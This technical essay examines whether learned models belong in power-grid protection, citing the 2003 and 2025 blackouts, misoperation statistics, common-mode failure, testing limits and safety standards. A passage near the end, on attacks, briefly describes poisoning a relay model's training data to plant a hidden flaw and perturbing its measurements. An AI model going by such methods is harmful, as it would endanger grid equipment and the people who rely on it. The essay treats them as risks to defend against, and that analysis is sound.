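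When a tree brings down a wire, relays disconnect the line. Some customers beyond the break could get power from a neighbouring line. To arrange this, the operator must first open a switch on each side of the damage and then close a switch that ties the two lines together. If the tie closes first, the neighbouring line feeds the broken wire, which may be lying next to a repair crew. AI can draft the switching sequence faster than a busy operator can, and a good draft restores power sooner. But the operator should check the draft against the network diagram and confirm with the crew before operating any switch. The model doesn't need write access, because typing the commands takes little time compared with making sure they are right.

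The rerouted customers are now at the end of a longer line, so their voltage sags. A voltage regulator, a transformer that adjusts its output in small steps, can correct this. Today, fixed logic in the regulator usually controls those steps. AI could coordinate several regulators and solar inverters, a task that Jones and colleagues list among the uses of AI for control. A typical step is five-eighths of one percent, or 0.75 volts on a 120-volt supply. A model that kept raising the voltage by mistake would need eight steps to get from 120 to 126 volts, the usual upper limit in the United States. With a 30-second delay before each step, that would take four minutes. A fixed limit in the regulator can block any further step, and the regulator can return to its own local logic. These delays and limits make it reasonable to let AI act without approval, provided that one model cannot move hundreds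 of regulators at once.

The relay had tripped before anyone involved knew that the wire had fallen, so no operator could have approved the trip, and a copy of the data on the business network would have arrived too late. A fault that burns for a minute can destroy a transformer, whereas a minute of low voltage is a nuisance. The utility can limit how far the AI may move the voltage regulator, but it cannot do the same with a breaker, which is either open or closed. Only one of the safeguards that make AI acceptable in the other three tasks also works for protection: fixed logic that can block a wrong trip or clear a fault that the model has missed.

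## How can one wrong protection action black out a region?

One wrong trip seldom causes a blackout by itself. Operators follow the N-1 criterion, which means they run the grid so that it can lose any single line, transformer or generator, even for no reason, and stay within its limits. A wrong trip leads to a large blackout only if the grid has already used up that margin or if many protection devices respond wrongly to the same conditions within seconds of one another. Simultaneous errors are the bigger worry with AI, because a utility that trusted a learned model would probably install copies of it in many relays.

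### From a false trip to a cascade

When a breaker disconnects a line, the power on that line shifts immediately to the remaining lines. For example, three identical lines, each rated for 800 megawatts, might together carry 1,500 megawatts to a city. If a relay trips one of them by mistake, the other two carry 750 megawatts each, which is within their rating. But if one line is already out for repair, the same mistake puts all 1,500 megawatts on the last line, nearly twice its rating.

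Heating rises with the square of the current, so the last line now produces four times as much heat as it did at 750 megawatts. The metal expands, the line sags, and some minutes later it may touch a tree. If it does, its relay trips and the city loses power. Only the first trip was an error, because contact with the tree is a real fault. Engineers call this a cascade, a chain of outages in which each disconnection overloads or destabilises the rest of the grid.

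Losing lines also affects the voltage. An alternating-current grid needs reactive power, which flows back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields and does no net work. A shortage lowers the voltage and a surplus raises it. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, so the voltage falls when the remaining lines take over the load of a line that has tripped. Capacitors that support the voltage then supply less reactive power, because their output varies with the square of the voltage. At 90 percent of normal voltage, they supply only 81 percent as much. This worsens the shortage and lowers the voltage further, and if the cycle continues, the result is voltage collapse.

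Voltage can also rise too high when lightly loaded lines produce surplus reactive power, and power plants may then disconnect to protect their equipment.

A false trip at a power plant, or on the only line that serves it, removes supply and lowers the frequency of the whole interconnected grid. Reserves normally cover the loss of one large plant. If several plants trip at once, automatic load shedding cuts off customers to bring demand back in line with supply. If that isn't enough, more generators trip, because running at low frequency can damage their turbines.

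### When protection fails to trip

When protection fails to trip, the first damage occurs at the fault. For a given current, the heat released is proportional to the fault's duration, so a fault that backup protection clears in 0.4 seconds releases five times the heat of one that main protection clears in 0.08 seconds. That can be enough to melt conductors, or to rupture a transformer and ignite its oil.

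A short circuit also disturbs the rest of the grid. Generators near it can't deliver their full power, so they speed up, and they lose synchronism if the fault lasts too long.

In February 2008, an engineer investigating a faulty switch at a Miami substation turned off two levels of protection, according to the utility, Florida Power & Light. When a short circuit followed, the disabled relays, which had no defect, could not clear it, and it burned for about 1.7 seconds until more distant relays acted. The disturbance disconnected more than 20 transmission lines and over 4,000 megawatts of generation.

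Some faults draw too little current for ordinary relays to detect. A broken wire on dry ground may carry less current than customers normally use, so an overcurrent relay set above the normal load will not trip. The wire stays live, and its arc can start a fire. A more sensitive setting might detect the fault, but it would also cause more false trips.

### August 2003: heavy load that looked like a fault

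On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The trouble started in northern Ohio, where several 345-kilovolt lines touched trees that the utility, FirstEnergy, had not trimmed. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realise how much of the grid they had lost. Up to this point, the relays had disconnected lines only in response to real faults.

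At 16:05:57 a relay tripped another 345-kilovolt line, Sammis–Star, although the line had no fault. The relay acted on Zone 3, its long-reaching backup zone. The line was carrying more than its emergency rating while the voltage was low, so the relay measured an impedance within the range set to indicate a distant fault.

In the earlier example of a 230-kilovolt line with a Zone 3 reach of 60 ohms, it would take about 2,200 amperes at normal voltage to bring the measured impedance down to that reach, ignoring the angle between voltage and current. At 85 percent of normal voltage, less than 1,900 amperes would be enough. So the relay becomes more likely to trip on load when voltage is low, which is also when losing the line would harm the grid most.

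The loss of Sammis–Star cut the 345-kilovolt route into northern Ohio from the south-east. About three minutes later two more major lines tripped within eight seconds of each other, and the flow from Michigan into northern Ohio rose from 200 megawatts to 2,300. At 16:10:36 the lines across Michigan began to trip. Power for Detroit and Cleveland then had to come the long way round Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan rose from around 300 megawatts to 3,700. Relays between Pennsylvania and New York treated the surge as a fault and tripped those lines as well.

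In less than five minutes, Zone 3 relay elements, and Zone 2 elements set to act like them, tripped 14 important lines. Some relays in Michigan reached far past the end of their own lines with no intentional delay. Investigators found that all of these relays had operated as set. They concluded that the relays greatly widened and accelerated the blackout but did not cause it.

They argue that if the relays had left the lines in service, operators might have had between 15 minutes and an hour to disconnect some customers and keep the power on for the rest. An overloaded line can take 20 or 30 minutes to sag into something, and one Ohio line had lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that operators who had missed the problem for most of the afternoon would have recognised it in time. Automatic undervoltage load shedding would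 have been more likely to work, but northern Ohio had none.

NERC's 2004 report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, similarly treats the loss of the Sammis–Star line as the turning point, after which the cascade would have been very hard or impossible to stop with the protection then installed. It also faults the industry for applying the available protection technology inconsistently.

The relays also helped limit the blackout that day. They disconnected lines at the edges of the disturbance, which separated healthy areas from the unstable part of the grid, and most of New England and the Canadian Maritimes kept their power. If the relays had not tripped, equipment would have burned out and the blackout might have been even larger.

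### April 2025: plants that disconnected on high voltage

The Iberian blackout began with voltage that was too high. According to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost power, and parts of Spain were without it for up to 16 hours. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes it as the first blackout on the continental European grid to involve a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage. A panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators investigated the blackout.

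Most of Spain's solar and wind plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they produced. When a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. The lines also carried less power, which raised the voltage further and made other plants more likely to disconnect.

There was little margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the level at which power plants could disconnect. POWER Magazine reports that Spanish rules let the 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while the usual European ceiling is 420. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. In the half hour before the collapse, operators had also reduced exports and reconnected lines to damp two episodes of power oscillation, and both measures raised the voltage.

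ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence of the main losses:

| Time | What disconnected | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants behind one transformer in Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
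| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are open | |

The whole grid was down by 12:33:24, less than half a minute after the Granada trip.

Whether the Granada trip was an error depends on where the voltage is measured. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, reports that the voltage on the 400-kilovolt side was below 418 kilovolts before the trip and 424 after it. Both are within limits, so the company calls the disconnection incorrect. But it infers that the voltage on the plant's side of the transformer may have been too high, because the transformer had not yet adjusted to the rising grid voltage. In that case, the relay measured a real overvoltage and tripped as its owner had set it to, but the grid still lost a plant it needed.

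Red Eléctrica calls five of the generation trips inappropriate and lacks the measurements to judge several others. In one of the trips, the owner of a solar plant in Cáceres reported a voltage below the level that the rules required the plant to withstand for an hour. Red Eléctrica also points out that these limits set how long a plant must stay connected, but some owners seem to have treated them as the point at which to trip.

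Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the plants, since voltage control is part of its own job. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, which have the opposite interest, paid for EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). The review describes repeated overvoltages and disconnections in Spain before that day and treats them as symptoms of a wider problem with voltage control.

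The expert panel supports part of each account. It found that many protection settings violated the applicable requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. It also found too little voltage control, including from conventional plants. Digital Substation, a trade publication for protection engineers, counts at least ten noncompliant trips in the final report. Some relays measured the voltage away from the plant's connection to the grid, and some tripped without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

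Slow human action also contributed. Shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, could have held the voltage down, but Spanish operators switched them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected, partly because operators had switched some reactors off when the oscillations lowered the voltage. They had no time to connect the rest. The panel wants this switching automated, which simple fixed logic can do.

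### Relays that erred and relays that worked as set

In both blackouts, most of the harmful trips came from devices that followed their settings. A device can also act on a false measurement or fail to follow its settings. The difference matters for the debate about AI because replacing a device does not correct a bad decision about when it should trip.

| Action | Did the device work as set? | Did the action suit the grid? |
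|---|---|---|
| 2003: Zone 3 trips Sammis–Star | Yes | No. It treated heavy load as a distant fault |
| 2003: A remedial action scheme in New Brunswick shuts down 380 MW of generation | No. It was meant for the loss of a line that had stayed in service | No |
| 2025: Overvoltage protection disconnects plants in Granada | Apparently | No. Voltage on the transmission side was within limits |
| 2025: Load shedding disconnects pumps and customers as frequency falls | Yes | Only in part. It supported frequency but raised the voltage |
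| 2025: A relay trips the Arganda–Loeches line near Madrid | No. A voltage sensor gave a false reading | No, though the collapse was already under way |
| 2025: Relays open the lines to France | Yes | Yes. They kept the collapse out of France |

The load shedding is the most awkward case for anyone who defends fixed logic, because fixed logic applies the same remedy even when conditions make it harmful. The load shedding worked as designed, disconnecting about 2,000 megawatts of pumps at 49.5 hertz and more as the frequency fell. But its designers had planned for a shortage of generation at normal voltage. With less load on the lines, the voltage rose, and Red Eléctrica says that this spread the problem into the northern half of the country.

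Nobody can say whether a learned model would have done better. The event was the first of its kind in Europe, so a model trained on past European blackouts would have had no example of it. Engineers could have simulated such an event to train the model, but then they could also have written a rule for it.

### How often protection errs

Protection systems that use fixed logic and are run by people fail regularly. NERC requires North American companies to report misoperations, and it calculates each region's rate by dividing misoperations by total protection operations, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). ReliabilityFirst oversees the grid in the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic states. The assessment also says that NERC's 2025 review of the grid again listed misoperations as a concern, because one can make a disturbance much worse.

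Even after years of improvement, roughly one protection operation in 20 is wrong. In western North America, the rate was 4.55 percent in 2024, the lowest in five years, according to the *2024 Misoperations Report Summary* (2025) from WECC, which monitors reliability there. In *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, Bernhagen reported a rate of nearly 6 percent for the Midwest, the lowest in six years, and expected about the same for 2025.

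Human error causes most misoperations. Incorrect settings accounted for 41 percent of the western misoperations in 2024. For the last quarter of 2025, WECC counted 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations, a rate of 4.3 percent. Wrong settings caused 17 of them and relay failures 11. Another 10 happened because someone left equipment in the wrong state after working on it, for example with a test switch still open.

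Only six of the 53 were failures to trip or slow trips. The rest were trips that should not have happened. An older Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, *NERC MISOPS*, found the same imbalance across North America, as one would expect when engineers lean towards dependability.

The rate leaves out the many times a relay correctly stays closed during a disturbance elsewhere, so it is not the chance that a relay will err in a given storm. It also counts a false trip that nobody notices the same as one that starts a cascade. Because it averages separate events, it cannot be used to estimate how likely many relays are to fail together.

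### One flaw in thousands of relays

Suppose 1,000 relays measure the same disturbance, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of tripping wrongly. On average, one will. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more false trips is about one in nine million. Now suppose all 1,000 relays run the same flawed model, and one disturbance in 1,000 triggers the flaw. The average is still one false trip per disturbance, but all 1,000 relays trip together in that one disturbance and none trips wrongly in the other 999.

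Engineers call this common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats many devices at once. Both groups of relays in the example would have the same long-run misoperation rate, but only one group threatens the whole region. A utility could therefore install a learned model, see its misoperation rate fall for years, and still face a greater risk of a large blackout.

Shared flaws also weaken redundancy. In the earlier example, two independent relays each miss one fault in 100, so both miss the same fault once in 10,000. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, both miss about one fault in 900. This is why many utilities protect important lines with two relays of different makes or operating principles. Installing the same learned model in both relays would undo much of the benefit, and installing two models trained on the same simulated faults might too.

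If the simulations used to train a model left out how a new type of battery plant behaves in a short circuit, every copy of the model could misjudge faults near such plants. An update could also introduce a flaw. A vendor might retrain the model to fix one problem, create another without noticing, and send the new version to all its customers. Tests would catch such flaws only if they happened to include the conditions that trigger them.

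### Do ordinary relays already carry this risk?

Relays can share a flaw because thousands of them run the same manufacturer's firmware, the software built into the device, and engineers in different companies take their settings from the same guides. Investigators of the 2003 blackout identified the Zone 2 and Zone 3 relays as a common-mode failure that sped the cascade across Ohio and Michigan. The flaw those relays shared was a normal way of setting them.

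A clearer case of shared device logic came in August 2016, when a wildfire in southern California caused faults on transmission lines. Almost 1,200 megawatts of solar generation was lost, although the plants were sound. The inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels to the grid, ran ordinary fixed logic. NERC found that many of them had misread the brief voltage distortion as a dangerously low frequency and tripped immediately.

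Small solar systems behaved alike in Spain too. According to POWER Magazine, data from two inverter manufacturers link the rise in grid voltage to rooftop systems tripping on overvoltage. Each system hardly matters on its own, but grid companies couldn't observe or control them, and together they added to the cascade.

Large customers can also disconnect at the same time. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, reports that data centres cut demand on PJM's grid by 3,000 megawatts within seconds in 2026. This does not prove that the sites shared a flaw, since one deep voltage dip can reach many sites and give each good reason to switch to backup power.

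Relays with identical firmware can also fail together, so the risk of common-mode failure alone cannot justify keeping AI out of relays while accepting that firmware. But a learned model could make the risk worse. Relays with the same firmware still have different settings, because engineers calculate them for each line, and this limits how many will err in the same conditions. A vendor that sold one trained model for every line would remove much of that variety. Retraining would probably also mean more frequent updates than relays get now, and each update could spread a new mistake.

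A learned protection model would also be harder to repair. After the 2003 blackout, NERC could describe the problem with Zone 3 relays in terms of current and voltage, so companies could calculate which of their relays had the same weakness without waiting for another blackout. If a learned model failed in one disturbance, engineers might not be able to work out which other disturbances would make it fail.

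AI might, however, prevent some of today's errors. If better tools had eliminated every setting error in the West in the last quarter of 2025, the misoperation rate would have dropped from 4.3 to 2.9 percent. A model could catch many of these mistakes without making the trip decision, by checking an engineer's settings before anyone enters them, and an engineer could still overrule it.

Common-mode failure is therefore a good reason to limit how many relays depend on one model and to install any update at a few substations first. It is a weaker argument against trying a learned model in a single substation alongside a conventional relay of a different design.

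### What attackers could do, and what AI would add

The Spanish government's investigation ruled out a cyberattack in the Iberian blackout, the trade outlet Enlit reports. But someone who wanted to cause a cascade would have good reason to take an interest in relays, and at least one group already has.

In December 2016, attackers opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off power to part of the city for about an hour. Their software also contained a component meant to stop protective relays from responding. Analysts at the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the outage may have been the first step in a larger attack. In their scenario, crews would rush to restore power by hand, and with the relays disabled, the next fault or overload could damage equipment that takes months to replace. The component did not work, so the attackers' full intention can only be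 inferred. The targeted relays used conventional logic, which does not protect against this kind of attack.

A learned model would give attackers some additional targets, including its training data. Someone who altered the fault records or simulations might teach the model to ignore a certain kind of fault or to trip on a harmless pattern. The relay would then arrive at the substation already compromised, and tests based on the same corrupted data could miss the flaw. A conventional relay has no training data. Someone could still tamper with its settings file, but an engineer who compares that file with the original calculation has a fair chance of spotting the change. A deliberate flaw is much harder to find among the thousands of numbers in a trained model.

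An attacker who controls a relay's measurements can also make it act wrongly, whether or not it uses a learned model. But to trip a distance relay, the false measurements have to imply an impedance within its reach. On the earlier example line, that means moving the reading from 221 ohms to 60 or less. Researchers in other fields, such as image recognition, have shown that small changes spread over many inputs can change a learned model's answer. Such changes would be harder for a monitoring system to detect.

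This threat depends heavily on how measurements reach the relay. If copper wires connect the sensors directly to the relay, an attacker would generally have to be on site to alter the measurements, but if the substation sends digitised measurements over a local network, access to that network might be enough.

The most practical concern may be the connections that AI would need. A relay with fixed logic can work for years without contact with its manufacturer. To monitor a model and retrain it on new fault records, a vendor would need to receive data from the substation and send updates back. Many utilities already have remote access to their relays, but a regular update channel is more valuable to an attacker than an engineer's occasional access, because whoever took over the vendor's end could reach every customer's relays.

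Separating networks, as utilities do for advisory AI, helps less with protection AI because the model has to sit in the relay. A utility can still refuse automatic updates, check that each update comes from the vendor, and have its own staff test and install it. It can also keep a conventional relay as a backup. The backup needs its own measurements and trip circuit, and it must not accept updates through the channel the AI model uses. Otherwise, an intruder who corrupts the model can disable the backup too.

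## Why do engineers trust fixed logic more than a learned model?

Engineers can calculate what a conventional relay should do before they test it. If the test results match, they can use the same rule to predict what the relay will do in the cases between the tests. Engineers can run the same tests on a learned model with the same equipment, but it has no readable rule from which to work out the untested cases. This difference affects every stage of a relay's life, from the factory to the investigation of a wrong trip. The kind of model that might go into a relay is mostly not random, so the lack of a readable rule is a better reason for caution than the common complaint that AI is random.

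### Type tests

Before a new relay design goes into service, a laboratory tests it against IEC 60255, the international standards for protective relays. These type tests cover the protection function and the hardware, including its resistance to heat and electrical interference. Engineers trust relays only after such testing and certification, according to Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) in *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection*.

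The tester knows in advance when the relay should trip. The overcurrent relay described earlier, with a time multiplier of 0.1, should trip after 0.43 seconds at five times its current setting and 0.30 seconds at ten times. If it does, the tester has good reason to expect 0.33 seconds at eight times, because the formula gives a smooth curve and the relay has followed it on both sides. A neural network trained to imitate the relay could be right at five and ten times the setting and wrong at eight. That is unlikely in such a simple case, but a model that reads whole waveforms has far more possible inputs between any two tests.

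PSRC estimates that conventional relay testing takes thousands of cases and expects learned models to need many more. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety systems, gives one reason (India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024). Testers can aim a test at each part of ordinary software because the structure of the code roughly matches the structure of the problem, which isn't true of most learned models.

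### Settings and commissioning

After a relay design passes its type test, engineers use a coordination study to set each relay for the line it protects. In the earlier example, the relay nearer the fault trips after 0.30 seconds and its backup after 0.59, and the engineer can calculate the 0.29-second margin from two formulas. If a learned model replaced the nearer relay, she would have to estimate its trip time from simulated faults or impose a fixed time limit on it. PSRC complains that many researchers ignore this problem and treat one relay as if it worked alone.

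In a learned model, training data also do part of the job of settings. When a new line changes the grid, an engineer recalculates a conventional relay's reach, but a learned model may need retraining. PSRC warns that retraining could take the relay out of service and leave equipment unprotected. A utility could avoid this by training a copy elsewhere and swapping it in, so the bigger problem is probably testing the new version.

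During commissioning, technicians connect a test set to the installed relay and inject currents and voltages that imitate faults. They check the wiring, the settings and whether the breaker opens. For the relay with a Zone 1 reach of 24 ohms, they might simulate a fault at 23 ohms, which should make the relay trip immediately, and one at 25 ohms, which should make it trip only after the Zone 2 delay. A learned model also has a boundary between tripping and waiting, but nobody knows beforehand where it is, and it may differ from one kind of fault to another.

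Basic test sets produce clean, steady waves. These work for testing a distance relay because it filters out most of the irregularities in a real fault's waveform, but a model trained on realistic waveforms may react differently to an artificial one. Technicians would then have to play back recorded or simulated faults, which modern test sets can do. PSRC recommends field-testing learned models like any other protection scheme, possibly including a period in which the model only monitors.

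### Maintenance and retraining

North American law requires periodic maintenance, which for a digital relay mostly concerns the equipment around its logic. Technicians check the measurements, the trip circuit and the battery, and compare the settings with the approved file. The logic doesn't wear out, and neither does a frozen model. But drift can still make the model less accurate. TR 5469 lists a replacement sensor with a slightly different bias as one cause.

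Conventional settings go out of date too, but engineers can correct one part of a protection scheme without changing another. If an engineer lengthens the Zone 2 delay, Zone 1 works as before and its earlier test results remain valid. Retraining a model changes many of its internal numbers at once, so a correction for faults near a new battery plant might also alter its response to lightning on the other side of the county.

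TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can disrupt what the model has learned about another, and that engineers can't test each effect separately. Its rules for changes come from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, which requires engineers to analyse the impact, recheck the changed software and everything it affects, and revalidate the whole system if the impact warrants it. A change to a conventional relay may alter only a single timer, but retraining usually changes a whole neural network, so all the earlier tests have to be repeated. Computers can easily rerun the simulated tests, but someone still has to decide whether small differences in thousands of results matter.

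### After a wrong trip

Digital relays record the waveforms around a trip, and engineers can replay them through the relay or a copy of it. With conventional logic, they can see which element acted and why. Suppose Zone 3 has a reach of 60 ohms and tripped because heavy load lowered the measured impedance to 58. An engineer can shorten the reach to 50, calculate how much load the line can now carry without a trip, and check that the zone still covers the faults it must provide backup for.

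Replaying an event through a frozen model also reproduces its error, but the cause is hard to find. One of the simpler neural networks that Oelhaf and colleagues tested feeds 6,144 measurements into a single layer of 100 units. It has more than 600,000 adjustable numbers, and an engineer is unlikely to find one that caused the error. Software can estimate which parts of the waveform most influenced the answer. According to TR 5469, such tools can be useful after an incident, but an explanation can be clear and coherent and still be wrong.

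When a learned model mishandles an event, engineers usually add that event to the training data and retrain. One new example among thousands may change the model little, but giving it extra weight may make the model worse at handling other events. This is why PSRC considers physics-based relays easier to correct. It also notes that they fail "predictably".

### How many clean trials would be enough?

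Without a rule to reason from, engineers can still test a model many times and count its failures. Suppose it has an unknown chance p of failing on a randomly chosen fault. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure support an upper bound of one failure in 100, and a bound of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 such trials. If the model fails once, the same bound requires about 47,000 trials. If engineers retrain the model to fix that failure, they have a new model, and strictly speaking the count restarts at zero.

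Real faults are too rare to supply these numbers quickly. PSRC cites figures from 2020 for the State Grid Corporation of China, which had about 2,000 faults on 620,000 kilometres of high-voltage lines, or one a year for every 310 kilometres. At that rate, a 100-kilometre line would take about 93,000 years to produce 30,000 faults. The whole network would take 15 years, during which the grid would change. If three-phase faults make up 5 percent of the total, as in the American guide cited earlier, the network has about 100 of them a year and would take 300 years to produce as many.

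The trials must also be independent. Oelhaf and colleagues cut a public set of 9,022 simulated faults on one 90-kilovolt system into 261,638 overlapping 20-millisecond windows, 29 for each fault. If a model classified every window correctly, counting windows as trials would give a bound of about one failure in 87,000, while counting faults would give one in 3,000. Windows from the same fault are so similar that the researchers never split them between training and testing.

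Finally, the trials must represent the faults the relay will encounter. A simulator can easily produce 30,000 faults, but the resulting bound applies only to simulated faults. PSRC reports that real faults often look different from simulated ones, and wants every model tested on field data before use, however it was trained. Utilities can also cause faults on purpose as a test, but these tests are expensive and can damage equipment, and many utilities are giving them up.

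PSRC also warns that a 99.9 percent success rate could still mean dozens of errors a day across a major grid. The number of errors depends on what counts as a trial. If only faults count, China's 2,000 faults a year would lead to about two errors a year. Dozens of errors a day would require tens of thousands of daily decisions, most of them decisions not to trip. That is possible, since one disturbance reaches many relays, but PSRC doesn't say how many decisions its estimate assumes.

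Conventional relays don't pass 30,000 real faults before installation either. If type tests were treated as random trials, 3,000 passes without a failure would support an upper bound of only one failure in 1,000. Engineers accept this because the 3/n calculation assumes they know nothing about the device except its test results. They also know the rule a relay follows and have decades of experience with relays that use it.

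### Could a mathematical proof replace the trials?

A proof can cover an unlimited number of inputs. The best-known example comes from aviation, where regulators also doubt that testing alone is enough. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes Reluplex, a program that proved ten properties of small neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The computing effort grows exponentially with network size, so in practice such proofs cover only limited regions of the input. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports a similar restriction for models that calculate how to run power plants. Exact methods can establish the worst possible violation of a grid limit, but typically only for moderately sized neural networks and linear constraints.

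For a relay model, defining what to prove may be a bigger obstacle than network size, since 100 units is a small network. For a distance relay, "never trip on load" means never tripping when the impedance is above a certain value. For a model that takes waveforms as input, someone would have to define mathematically every waveform that counts as load. Anyone who could do that completely would already have much of what they need to write a fixed rule. A partial proof could still be useful, such as a proof that the model never trips when the current is below a set value.

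### Randomness, opacity and unfamiliar faults

Objections to learned protection often treat randomness, opacity and failure on unfamiliar faults as one problem, but they have different remedies.

Randomness is a good reason to keep most language models away from trip decisions, but a frozen classifier with no built-in randomness doesn't have this problem. A simple network also takes about the same time to process every set of measurements, so its response time is easier to guarantee. Processors can round numbers slightly differently, so engineers should test the model on the hardware that will go into the substation.

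Even so, repeatability helps less than it seems to. TR 5469 observes that a deterministic model can look random because its surroundings vary so much. Two lightning strikes on the same tower will not produce identical measurements, so an engineer who can reproduce a past error exactly may still not know how the model will respond to the next strike.

A learned model's opacity makes its errors harder to foresee and repair. PSRC asks anyone who wants to replace a relay with a learned model to explain why it would work better. If the model uses the same features as the relay, the developer has to explain why it would separate faults from harmless events more reliably. If it uses abstract features with no clear link to physics, the developer has to explain why it would work at all. A model might do better because algorithms can find patterns in large data sets that people miss, and because high-frequency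 signals contain information about faults that simple circuit laws can't describe. But the developer has to show that this helps in the specific case.

Opacity is also a matter of degree. Fixed logic can be hard to understand too, because a modern relay can have hundreds of settings. And engineers can sometimes extract a simple relationship from a learned model, check it, and use it like any other engineering knowledge. TR 5469 would then allow them to follow the existing safety standards.

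The most serious objection to a learned model is that it may fail on faults unlike those in its training data. Models can handle some new cases, so TR 5469 overstates the problem when it says, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." When Oelhaf and colleagues withheld the faults with the highest or lowest resistance from training, a neural network still classified them almost as well as before. But those faults came from the same simulator and the same lines as the training data, and a new kind of power plant would be a much bigger change.

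A distance relay can handle a current that nobody has tested, because the relation between voltage, current and impedance still holds. But its rule relies on assumptions about how power plants behave during a fault, and solar, wind and battery plants connected through power electronics can violate them. Engineers can test both relays and learned models under a wider range of conditions. With a learned model, they can also add a check for unfamiliar inputs and switch to fixed logic when it finds one, if the check is fast and reliable enough.

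### Fixed logic has faced only the faults engineers imagined

Supporters of learned models can fairly reply that conventional protection has a similar weakness. Engineers test relays on faults they have thought of and calculate settings for scenarios they have chosen. The Zone 3 relays that spread the 2003 blackout operated according to their settings. PSRC calls some protection design "a combination of science and art", with different engineers reaching different solutions to the same problem.

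Digital relays also depend on software, which PSRC notes can fail without warning because of a design error. Utilities have rarely included software in their reliability studies. Engineers can test a frozen model on the same bench as a relay, using the same recorded faults and far more simulated ones. If both pass, preferring the relay may seem arbitrary.

Engineers can test a learned model, and conventional protection has not been proven safe. But the same test score is better evidence for a relay than for a learned model, because engineers can use the relay's rule to predict its behaviour beyond the tests. If the rule turns out to be wrong, they can also find other relays with the same problem, as they could with Zone 3.

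How useful a readable rule is depends on how well the rule works. A line differential relay has a very good rule based on simple physics, but a readable rule helps little when a broken wire lies on dry ground and an overcurrent relay may detect nothing. PSRC similarly opposes replacing proven methods without a clear reason, but sees a use for learned models where engineers lack a good physical model of the problem.

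### What the safety standards accept

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that protect people and the environment, and isn't specific to grid relays. When TR 5469 appeared in 2024, mature safety standards did not deal with AI, and some prohibited it. The report divides AI technology into classes according to how well engineers can assure it:

- Class I: existing safety standards are sufficient. A simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer has checked could qualify.
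- Class II: existing standards cover only part of the problem, but additional methods can cover the rest.
- Class III: no known methods reduce the risk enough.

The report expects deep-learning models to fall into class II or III. It also grades each use by how closely the AI is involved in the safety function. The grid examples here are illustrations:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example on the grid |
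|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make its decisions | A model that trips a breaker |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, cannot make its decisions | A model that monitors the relay's own condition |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes trip logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decision | A tool that checks an engineer's settings |
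| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it | A model that changes power flows and so how often relays must act |
| D | Outside and unable to affect it | A storm forecast for scheduling crews |

Under this scheme, class III technology is acceptable only at level D. Levels A1 to C also exclude any model that keeps learning in service. This conflicts with PSRC's outline of a field installation, in which the model keeps learning from new data. A utility that followed TR 5469 would have to turn off that learning in any model that could trip a breaker.

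For class II, TR 5469 suggests fixed limits that override the AI, a backup with a different design, and test data matched to each known hazard. A relay developer would list hazards such as heavy load at low voltage and check that the tests include enough varied examples of each. TR 5469 is guidance and does not specify how many examples are enough.

Its successors are more specific about scope. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, as published by the British standards body BSI, applies to class I software, and to class II software only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft of part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), completed its enquiry stage in May 2025 and is listed for publication in September 2026. IEC describes the change to part 1 as a clarification that mostly refers readers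 to outside guidance, so the detail is left to TS 22440.

According to BSI, that specification will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI as a design tool. Its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains application examples and was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. A manufacturer that began designing a relay that uses a learned model at that time could see roughly what evidence it would need, but had no finished standard to follow.

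### A common format for the evidence

None of these documents describes how to test a learned model as a relay. Oelhaf and colleagues proposed a framework for this in August 2026. Their earlier review of 119 studies shows why the field needs one. Only 16 percent of the studies used real-world data, 1.7 percent released code or models, and 52.1 percent did not report how often they sampled the signals. A model that scores 99 percent on a simple line may score below 90 percent on a complicated grid, and readers often can't tell which kind of test produced a reported score.

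The framework requires researchers to specify seven things:

1. the protection task
2. the grid and the faults covered
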